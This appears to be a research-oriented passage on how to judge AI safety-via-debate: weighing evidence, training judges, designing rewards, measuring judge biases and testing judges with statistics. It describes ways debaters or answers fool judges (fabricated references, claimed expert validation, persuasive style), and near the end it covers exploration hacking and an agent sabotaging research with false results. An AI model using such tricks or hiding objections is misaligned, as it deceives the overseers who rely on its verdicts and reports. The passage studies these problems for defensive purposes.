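A number can also deserve more weight than a clever objection, though the fertiliser dispute could suggest otherwise. A second invented trial gives an example.

This time, researchers use 40 pairs of neighbouring plots and give every plot the same water. They toss a coin to decide which plot in each pair gets the fertiliser. The treated plot yields more in 34 of the 40 pairs, and A cites this result.

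B replies that the fertiliser works by supplying nitrogen, and that soil tests show the farm already has more nitrogen than wheat can use. B concludes that extra nitrogen can't raise the yield, so the fertiliser can't have worked. B cites a handbook for the limit on how much nitrogen wheat can use, and each step seems to follow from the one before.

If the fertiliser made no difference, the treated plot would come out ahead in at least 34 pairs only about four times in a million. Assuming the researchers ran the trial as they say, one of B's premises is almost certainly wrong or incomplete. The product may also contain sulphur, or the handbook's limit may come from a different soil, but the judge can side with A without knowing which explanation is right.

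A judge using "citations first" gets the right answer here, but would also have sided with A in the first trial, where A's number didn't support the conclusion. A judge using "verified facts only" could be misled by how well B's conclusion follows from the soil tests, and needs to check an inference against all the established facts, including those the debater left out. "Survival under checking" is simpler to apply, because B's argument predicts that treated plots will do no better than untreated ones, and the trial has already tested that prediction.

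A judge should give a measurement of the thing in dispute more weight than an argument if the measurement's design rules out the other explanations offered. The second trial meets this standard because of its coin toss and equal watering, but the first trial measured the combined effect of fertiliser and water, which was not the thing in dispute.

### Training the judge instead of writing a rule

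Researchers at Anthropic and New York University chose to train the judge instead of writing a fixed rule for it. Their agenda, summarised in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, is to train the judge on debates about questions with known answers while the debaters train against it. The judge learns which habits lead to correct verdicts while the debaters learn what convinces it. The judge considers the whole debate and does not have to reduce it to one disputed claim.

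In a small test within Radhakrishnan's experiment, a judge learned to predict the right answers after reading one argument for each answer. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge that saw the questions and answers but no arguments stayed at about 67%. The first judge therefore seems to have become better at reading arguments, not merely at guessing which answers are usually right.

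The main advantage of training a judge is that nobody has to anticipate every trick debaters might use. A trained judge might learn that debaters with a weak case tend to quote the start of a scene but not its end, a pattern that people writing rules would be unlikely to think of.

A judge trained without written criteria could just as easily learn a bad shortcut. If the side with more verified quotes is right in 80% of the training debates, the judge can be 80% accurate by counting quotes. The debaters will then add quotes until the shortcut stops working, and nobody will have written criteria to check for the problem. The judge also has to learn on questions with known answers, while people most need debate for questions whose answers are unknown.

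In the experiment, judge accuracy still fell substantially when one debater was much stronger than the other, although the trained judge did better than the untrained one. The judge did have one written rule, to trust only verified quotes. Combining that rule with training makes sense, because a program can enforce a rule about quotes while the judge learns how to weigh the rest.

### Does honest judging reward honest debating?

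In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski argued that having the judge simply decide which answer is more likely to be true could fail to train honest debaters. He wanted a judging strategy that makes honesty the best policy for fully trained debaters, gives useful feedback to debaters who are still learning, and is one that people would actually follow.

His example is a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The honest debater should split the list and give subtotals, as Alice did with the prime numbers, until the debaters disagree only about a sum the judge can do.

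Early in training, an honest judge has no reason to believe either debater's subtotals. The judge learns little about the total by checking one pair of numbers, so a debater gains nothing by splitting the list. Catching one debater in a mistake doesn't help much either, because the other may be just as unreliable.

Demski expected the opposite problem to appear late in training. If the debater who answers first can pick the best answer, the judge will come to expect the second debater to be wrong. The judge may then ignore the second debater's objections, in which case the first debater no longer has to justify anything.

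Demski also considered two fixed rules. The first comes from high-school debate, where a statement stands unless the other side refutes it, and a refutation stands unless someone refutes that. He rejected this because it rewards whoever gets the last word. The second rule is that a debater loses if they are the first to say something the judge can recognise as false, but this rewards saying as little as possible. For example, suppose one debater claims that a total is 92 and offers no details, while the other says it is 91 and gives subtotals of 50 and 41. The subtotals only give the first debater two more statements to attack.

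Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, pointed to the rules his team at OpenAI was using at the end of 2019. If the debaters disagreed about a subclaim, they spent the remaining rounds on it, and the judge decided the debate on that subclaim alone. By the time of the exchange, the team had changed the rules so that the debaters returned to the original question afterwards.

Christiano also proposed that when neither debater challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it for as many rounds as were left. With no rounds left, the judge would accept only what seems evident and otherwise make a best guess. In practice, the team simply told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable.

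Under the 2019 rules and Christiano's proposal, the debater who says 92 has to respond to the subtotals. If they accept both, they lose, because the judge can add 50 and 41. If they challenge the 50, the debate moves to the first half of the list. A debater who offers a justification therefore beats one who neither justifies an answer nor challenges the other side's.

Christiano conceded that the judge's assumption is false at the start of training, when a debater may get away with wrong subtotals because its opponent hasn't learned to challenge them. He expected the opponent to learn. He wrote that the open research question was basically how much a judge can infer from a claim that could survive a given number of rounds.

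Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, defended honest judging. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and each debater has an assigned side, the judge has no reason to expect the first speaker to be right. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his concerns. Assigning sides also changes the goal, because one debater now has to defend a falsehood, and the judge can only hope that the debate will usually expose it.

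The exchange shows that the verdict and the debaters' reward are separate decisions. A judge can give an honest opinion about the fertiliser and still reward a debater for laying out an argument that the other side could attack.

### Turning the verdict into a reward

The simplest reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Kosoy suggested rewarding each debater with the judge's probability for that debater's answer minus the judge's probability for the other answer. Radhakrishnan's experiment used the difference between the judge's logits. Logits are the scores a model computes for possible answers before converting them into probabilities. With two answers, the difference between them is the natural logarithm of the odds.

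| Judge's confidence in the debater's answer | Win or lose | Difference in probability | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.98 | 4.6 |

Rewarding debaters according to the judge's confidence gives a losing debater something to learn from. Suppose the judge is 80% sure that the fertiliser worked before B speaks, and 50% sure after B mentions irrigation. If B's reward is the probability the judge assigns to B's side minus the probability assigned to A's, it rises from −0.6 to 0. With a win-or-lose reward, B gets nothing for the improvement unless the judge's confidence that the fertiliser worked falls below 50%.

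The choice between the two confidence rewards also matters. With logits, moving the judge from 90% to 99% is rewarded slightly more than moving them from 50% to 90%. This encourages debaters to remove the judge's last doubts, even those the judge should keep. The difference in probability gives a much smaller reward for moving from 90% to 99%, so it seems the safer choice.

A judge should give no credit for a debater's confidence. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, debaters on average put their chance of winning at 73% at the start and 83% by the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished thinking their chance was above 75%, although only one could win.

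Misquotation needs a penalty separate from the verdict, because a debater who misquotes a source might still have the right answer. Making that debater lose automatically would be simpler, but it could mislead anyone who relied on the verdict. Suppose debater A misquotes a source, and the judge ignores the quotation but remains 80% confident in A's answer because of other evidence. The verdict should still be 80%. A's reward is 0.6, less a penalty of, say, 0.5, which leaves 0.1. The size of the penalty needed depends on the chance of catching the misquotation.

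The penalty should apply to changes in meaning, not to every quotation that fails an automatic match. A debater who drops a comma can simply correct it. But if a debater who changes "up to 10%" to "10%" can also correct it without a penalty, debaters lose nothing by trying such changes.

**Allowing no verdict** protects against forced guesses. In the Anthropic and NYU agenda, a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, which is meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments. Prasad and Nguyen's judges, by contrast, had to name a winner. All six agreed in only 23 of the 60 debates, and the side opposing the motion won about 72% of the time even though the motions were meant to be balanced. The researchers decided not to rely on the verdicts.

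A debater who expects to lose may prefer an undecided debate. With rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a debater with a 20% chance of winning has an expected reward of −0.6. If an undecided debate scores 0, that debater gains by making the subject too confusing for the judge to rule on. Penalizing both sides for an undecided debate would also punish the honest debater.

It is better to penalize only a debater who prevented a decision, for example by refusing to break down a disputed claim or to say what a term meant. If the evidence doesn't exist, the judge should penalize neither side. Courts handle this situation through the burden of proof, under which the party who has to prove a claim loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A team using debate to decide whether to act on an AI system's answer can do the same and decline to act unless the system has adequately supported its answer.

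### Too many criteria at once

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton give a reason not to put all of these rules into one long prompt. They tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, as judges of whether an AI system's reply broke a rule. Each model judged some replies against one rule at a time and against a whole set of rules together.

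In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The system said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when that rule was one of 57.

When judges applied a rule inconsistently, they were almost always more lenient when it was part of a larger set. The inconsistency grew with the size of the set in every model. Further training of the judge and clearer rules helped, but instructions to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

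Liao and colleagues' finding is a reason to be wary of long judging prompts, although they did not study debates. A ban on altered quotations may have little effect if it is item 19 of 30. Asking the judge to fill in a complete checklist may not help, since structured prompts did not reliably solve the problem. Giving the judge one criterion at a time, in separate calls to the model, avoids the long list.

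Separate calls also have drawbacks. When two judgements are inconsistent, the inconsistency doesn't show which one was right, and false alarms become more likely with each added rule. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time for each rule, and the errors are independent, a faultless reply has about a 68% chance of at least one false alarm across 57 rules. With five rules, the chance is about 10%. A short list is therefore better in both respects.

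### A sample judging form

The form below combines the approaches in this section, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It uses verified material to establish facts, scores decisive claims by how well they hold up when checked, and separates the verdict from penalties. Both debaters should see the form before they start. A model judge should answer each question in a separate call that includes any earlier answers it needs.

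The judge answers the first four questions for each decisive claim, up to three per side, and answers the last two once for the whole debate. The right-hand column shows the answers for A's causal claim in the original fertiliser dispute.

| Question | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the claim, in one sentence? | The judge's own words | The fertiliser caused the 12% difference |
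| 2. What kind of claim is it? | Reported fact, calculation, causal claim, prediction or recommendation | Causal claim |
| 3. What supports it? | A checked source, reasoning from checked facts, or only the debater's word | A checked source for the difference, and an unstated inference about its cause |
| 4. What did the check show? | Passed, partly passed, failed or not checked | Failed as argued, because the treated plots also had irrigation |
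| 5. Which answer do the surviving claims favour? | A probability for each side, or no verdict and the missing fact | No verdict: nobody has given the yield of irrigated plots without fertiliser |
| 6. Did a debater alter a quotation's meaning, invent a source or refuse to explain a disputed claim? | No, or the debater's name and the agreed penalty | No |

An answer to question 6 should never change the answer to question 5. The judge gives no credit or penalty for a claim marked "not checked", such as B's 10%. If B later produces an irrigation trial from a similar farm, the judge can return to question 4 for that claim and then reconsider the verdict.

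## Testing the judge before relying on its verdicts

A judge can fill in every line of a judging form and still side with whichever debater writes better. Before relying on a judge, a team should measure how much features unrelated to the truth affect the judge's verdicts. This requires debates whose correct answers the team knows and the judge doesn't.

### How style moves human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested people on debates about detective stories. Two language models read a story with a known culprit. One accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each presented some facts, made an argument and gave a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

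- anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first information one hears
- overlooking fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- taking jargon as a sign of expertise
- preferring the longer argument

Each of the 369 participants judged one of 68 debates. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had applied it equally to accusations of the culprit and of the innocent suspect.

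The estimated effects of the individual biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant because only about 75 people judged each kind. The experiment therefore shows that the four biases together had an effect, but it doesn't establish which of them work. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their gain may have come from content.

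Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so the average effect of jargon or length may well be smaller in ordinary debates. But training selects in much the same way, because it reinforces whatever wins. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, raising the chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points adds about 0.17 to a debater's expected reward per debate, whether the debater is honest or dishonest.

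Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed order, with the correct side first in two stories and second in the other two. The second pair may have been harder to solve.

Only 30% of judges could name the rewritten side afterwards. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

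### People who find what they expect

Judges can also mislead themselves while checking. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

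Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Several said they took finding nothing to contradict the answer as a reason to believe it, but this was weak evidence because they didn't know the field.

People who researched GPT-4's answers before judging them were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer without research.

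These participants had no opponent to point out what they had missed. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, the same team showed some people one argument for each answer. Those people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. A test of a judge should therefore include the accuracy of always accepting the model's answer, which neither group beat.

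### Fake references and claimed expertise

Most research on bias in model judges has had them assess single answers or pairs of answers, with no opponent to reply. It measures the judge's own weaknesses, some of which a good opponent might counteract.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of these weaknesses, covered 12 kinds of bias. To test for **authority bias**, the tendency to believe a claim because of who seems to support it, the researchers added a fake citation to one of two answers and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. ChatGPT kept its verdict in 66% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 87%. Fake web addresses had less effect than fake quotations or book references.

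Some of those changed verdicts had nothing to do with citations. GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict in 84.6% of cases with a fake citation, and in 85.6% of cases when it judged similar pairs twice with nothing changed. ChatGPT kept its verdict in 90.6% of cases when nothing changed, so the citations probably did affect its verdicts.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took solutions that each contained a deliberate error and added a sentence claiming that a mathematics expert had validated the solution. With that sentence added, GPT-3.5 gave scores 3% to 6% higher on all six sets of problems, while GPT-4o gave a higher score on one set and lower scores on the other five. A claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before was more effective with most judges, and combining two such techniques raised one model's scores by up to 10.6%.

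Labels can sway a judge even without an accompanying argument. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave judges pairs of answers, each labelled with a supposed source or date. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was attributed to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped.

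The judges' written reasons never mentioned the labels and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. However, Ye and colleagues found a judge that openly preferred an answer for its fake citations. Reading a judge's reasons can therefore reveal a bias, but an explanation that shows no bias doesn't rule one out.

An answer that looks scholarly can still mislead newer models. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added fabricated references and scholarly language to wrong answers and left the right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer in 79% of 500 pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71%, and Gemma 4 26B in 51%, which is about chance. The same models were right at least 91% of the time when the wrong answer had only a more confident tone or more professional formatting.

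These scores are for the altered pairs, so they don't show how many mistakes the references caused. A link checker would also catch many fabricated references before they reached a judge. The harder case is a real source, from a respected institution, that has little to do with the claim.

### Relevance or credibility

The fabricated references combined an impressive source with a statement on the right subject, so the results can't show which one persuaded the judge. The expert labels changed only how credible the author seemed.

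*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the relevance of explanations instead of citations. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers presented without an explanation, but only 29.7% of those presented with a plausible one. Generic text with no details about the answer made judges slightly more likely to reject wrong answers. An explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject wrong answers, but also raised the rejection of right answers by 30.7 percentage points.

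These judges clearly responded to whether an explanation fitted the question, but they were much worse at using the image to check whether the explanation was true. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques had about the same average effect as a plain justification.

A judge that notices an explanation about the wrong image may still overlook an irrelevant reference at the end of a sensible paragraph. The human experiments don't show whether people would notice one either, because Liu and colleagues allowed no outside sources and Recchia and colleagues' participants found their own. A direct test would give the same claim four different citations, one relevant and one irrelevant from a famous journal, and one of each from an obscure journal.

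The image experiment also shows why overall accuracy can hide a problem. Plausible explanations lowered average accuracy by less than two points, because judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Cai and colleagues separate a judge's ability to tell the two apart, d′, from its strictness, c:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

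Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. On average across judges, a plain explanation lowered the share of wrong answers rejected from 42.4% to 29.7% and the share of right answers rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. Calculated from these averages, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61, so the judges had not become worse at telling right from wrong. But c falls from −0.46 to −0.84, which means they had become much more lenient.

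General leniency can't show up this way in a debate where the judge has to pick one of two sides, but it matters in proposer-critic debate, where the judge accepts or rejects a single answer.

### Remedies and how well they work

Yin and colleagues compared three remedies for the bias that fabricated references cause in a judge. The first warned the judge about the bias before it decided. The second asked the judge to criticise its own verdict and then reconsider. In the third, a smaller model trained on other biases supplied the criticism. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

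| Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-criticism | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 wrong verdicts, and self-criticism corrected 28. In its self-criticism, Claude typically recognised that the reference was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

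Self-criticism worked better than a warning against length bias. It raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%, while the warning lowered it to 75.4%. A team therefore has to test each remedy against each bias.

The warning also named the exact trick. When Claude checked itself only for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on fake references rose to just 80.8%. Giving it definitions of all seven biases in the study worked as well as naming the right one, even though model judges tend to apply a rule less strictly when it is part of a long list.

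Other instructions have had mixed results. Hwang and colleagues told a judge to ignore attempts at persuasion, which reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language appeared in its reasoning. Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively, which raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

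Guidance for people has not done better. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their participants a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to research. These participants were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the others. Experts reviewed the questions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

Liu and colleagues suggest checklists, which researchers have proposed for courtroom judges, but didn't test them. They found that people whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave reasons. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, though perhaps these people were just better at solving mysteries.

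Removing a feature may be safer than asking the judge to ignore it. A program could hide authors' names and institutions until the judge has read the passage, then reveal them when the judge decides how far to trust the source, since real expertise is some reason to trust it.

### A test plan

The plan below needs debates with known answers that neither the debaters nor the judge encountered in training. Each test changes one thing about a debate and compares the new verdict with the original.

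| Change | Example from the fertiliser dispute | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same transcript again | Nearly always gives the same verdict |
| Swap the speaking order | B opens instead of A | Gives the same verdict |
| Remove the citations | The 12% stays but the trial report disappears | Becomes less sure of claims that relied on them |
| Add irrelevant citations | A cites a real paper on soil bacteria | Gives the same verdict |
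| Replace a source with one that doesn't support the claim | A pesticide trial replaces B's irrigation trial | Stops crediting the claim |
| Give the weaker case the better style | The wrong side's speeches become clearer and more confident | Gives the same verdict |

One test removes citations from a debate, and another replaces a source. Each change should affect the judge's confidence, and it should also change the verdict if the affected claim was decisive. Without these tests, a judge who ignored sources completely could get a perfect score.

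If debaters reply to each other, swapping the order means running the debate again, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the speech it answers. Whoever improves the style must not add facts or reasons. The judge should get as many source checks in testing as in real use, since a few checks can make verdicts worse. A model can judge every version in separate sessions, but a person should see only one version of each debate.

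The team should also decide in advance what result would make the judge unacceptable. Otherwise they will be tempted to call any shift small once they see the result.

### Calculating the shift and its uncertainty

Suppose 400 people each judge a debate with irrelevant citations. Half see the citations on side A, and half see them on side B. Side A wins 116 of 200 verdicts (58%) when it has the citations and 88 of 200 (44%) when side B has them.

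Moving the citations from B to A raised A's share by 14 points. That difference counts the citations' effect twice, once for each side, so the shift towards the side with the citations is half of it, or 7 points. Liu and colleagues calculated their shift similarly, using a statistical model of the verdicts. By the same measure, the expert label shifted GPT-4o's preferred answer by 9 points.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is

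½ × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.5 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 2 to 12 points. With 50 people in each group and the same percentages, it would run from −3 to 17, and the team couldn't say whether the citations had any effect. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 2,400 verdicts.

The formula assumes that verdicts are independent. If 400 people judge the same four debates, the result may depend on peculiarities of those four, so it is better to spread the verdicts over many debates. The team can then draw a new set of whole debates at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, recalculate the shift, and do this a few thousand times. The interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the results.

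A model judge can read both versions of a debate, which allows a more precise comparison. Suppose it is right in 240 of 300 original debates. After the wrong side gets a better style, 33 right verdicts become wrong and 9 wrong ones become right. Accuracy falls by 24 debates, or 8 points. If b and c are the changes in each direction and n is the number of debates, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(42 − 24² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 ≈ 2.1 points

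The interval for the fall in accuracy is therefore about 4 to 12 points. If repeating the original debates changes 10 right verdicts to wrong and 11 wrong verdicts to right, the judge is somewhat erratic, but those changes nearly cancel out, whereas better style produces a net loss of 24 right verdicts.

### Checking that the critic knows more than the judge

Even an unbiased judge gains little from a critic with no more knowledge than the judge has. Before any debate, the team should compare the accuracy of the two and count the questions that only one of them answers correctly.

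Suppose the critic and the judge assess the same 200 answers. Both are right about 110, only the critic is right about 44, only the judge is right about 20, and both are wrong about 26. The critic's accuracy is 77% and the judge's is 65%. The paired formula above gives an interval of about 4 to 20 points for the critic's 12-point advantage, so the advantage is probably real.

A debate has most to offer in the 44 cases where the critic was right and the judge, working alone, was wrong. Suppose that after hearing the critic, the judge gets 26 of these right, but the critic talks it out of 6 of the 20 answers that only the judge had right. If its other verdicts stay the same, it is now right about 150 answers, or 75%. That is a clear improvement on working alone, but accepting the critic's opinion every time would have given 77%.

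The judge might still be worth having if the critic could become dishonest. To find out, the team should repeat the test with a critic instructed to mislead. A judge that merely defers to the critic will do well in the first test and badly in the second.

### What a developer would still have to show

These tests would support only part of a case for relying on debate to make a system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a project led from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the rest. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for thinking that a particular system is safe where its developer plans to use it. The paper's example is an AI agent that an AI company trains through debate and uses for its own research. The agent might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone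 could yet make a strong case of this kind, and they name four claims that a developer would have to defend.

**Training has taught the models to debate well.** This assumption means that neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy. Rewards that have stopped rising are some evidence for it, but a model might be avoiding certain arguments so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A critic that did this might never raise an objection it didn't want people to know about. One proposed check is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed, and see whether the fixed debater's reward falls. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule out exploration hacking.

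Tests of the judge belong under the claim that debating well means being right, apart from a small share of errors. In the sketch, a model imitates human judges during training, so the developer has to limit both how far human verdicts depart from the truth and how far the model's verdicts depart from human ones. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, but not systematic ones. A consistent preference for jargon would be systematic, and debaters could learn to exploit it.

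Trial debates with known answers can measure such errors. But a judge who does well on mathematics may still do badly on research plans, and the trials cover only the biases that someone thought to test for. The developer would also have to say how much systematic error is acceptable, which the sketch leaves open. Even a perfect judge at the last step would not be enough if the debate's rules let obfuscated arguments win.

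To keep the error rate low during use, the sketch relies on continuing to debate the agent's real work and retraining it on the results. The agent would then face the same pressure to be correct as it did in training. The developer would have to update the agent often enough to prevent much drift, and should probably repeat the judge tests, since debaters may learn new ways to persuade.

The developer has to show that the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error is as harmful as the agent can make it and the errors may be coordinated. If the agent takes 2,000 actions before its environment is reset and 1% of them are bad, the developer has to show that 20 bad actions, chosen to do as much damage as possible, could not cause such harm. In their sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre that the company regularly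 resets, which limits what those actions could achieve.

That argument fails where a single bad action could be disastrous, because test debates can't establish a low enough error rate. A judge that makes no mistakes in 300 test debates could still have a true error rate of almost 1%.
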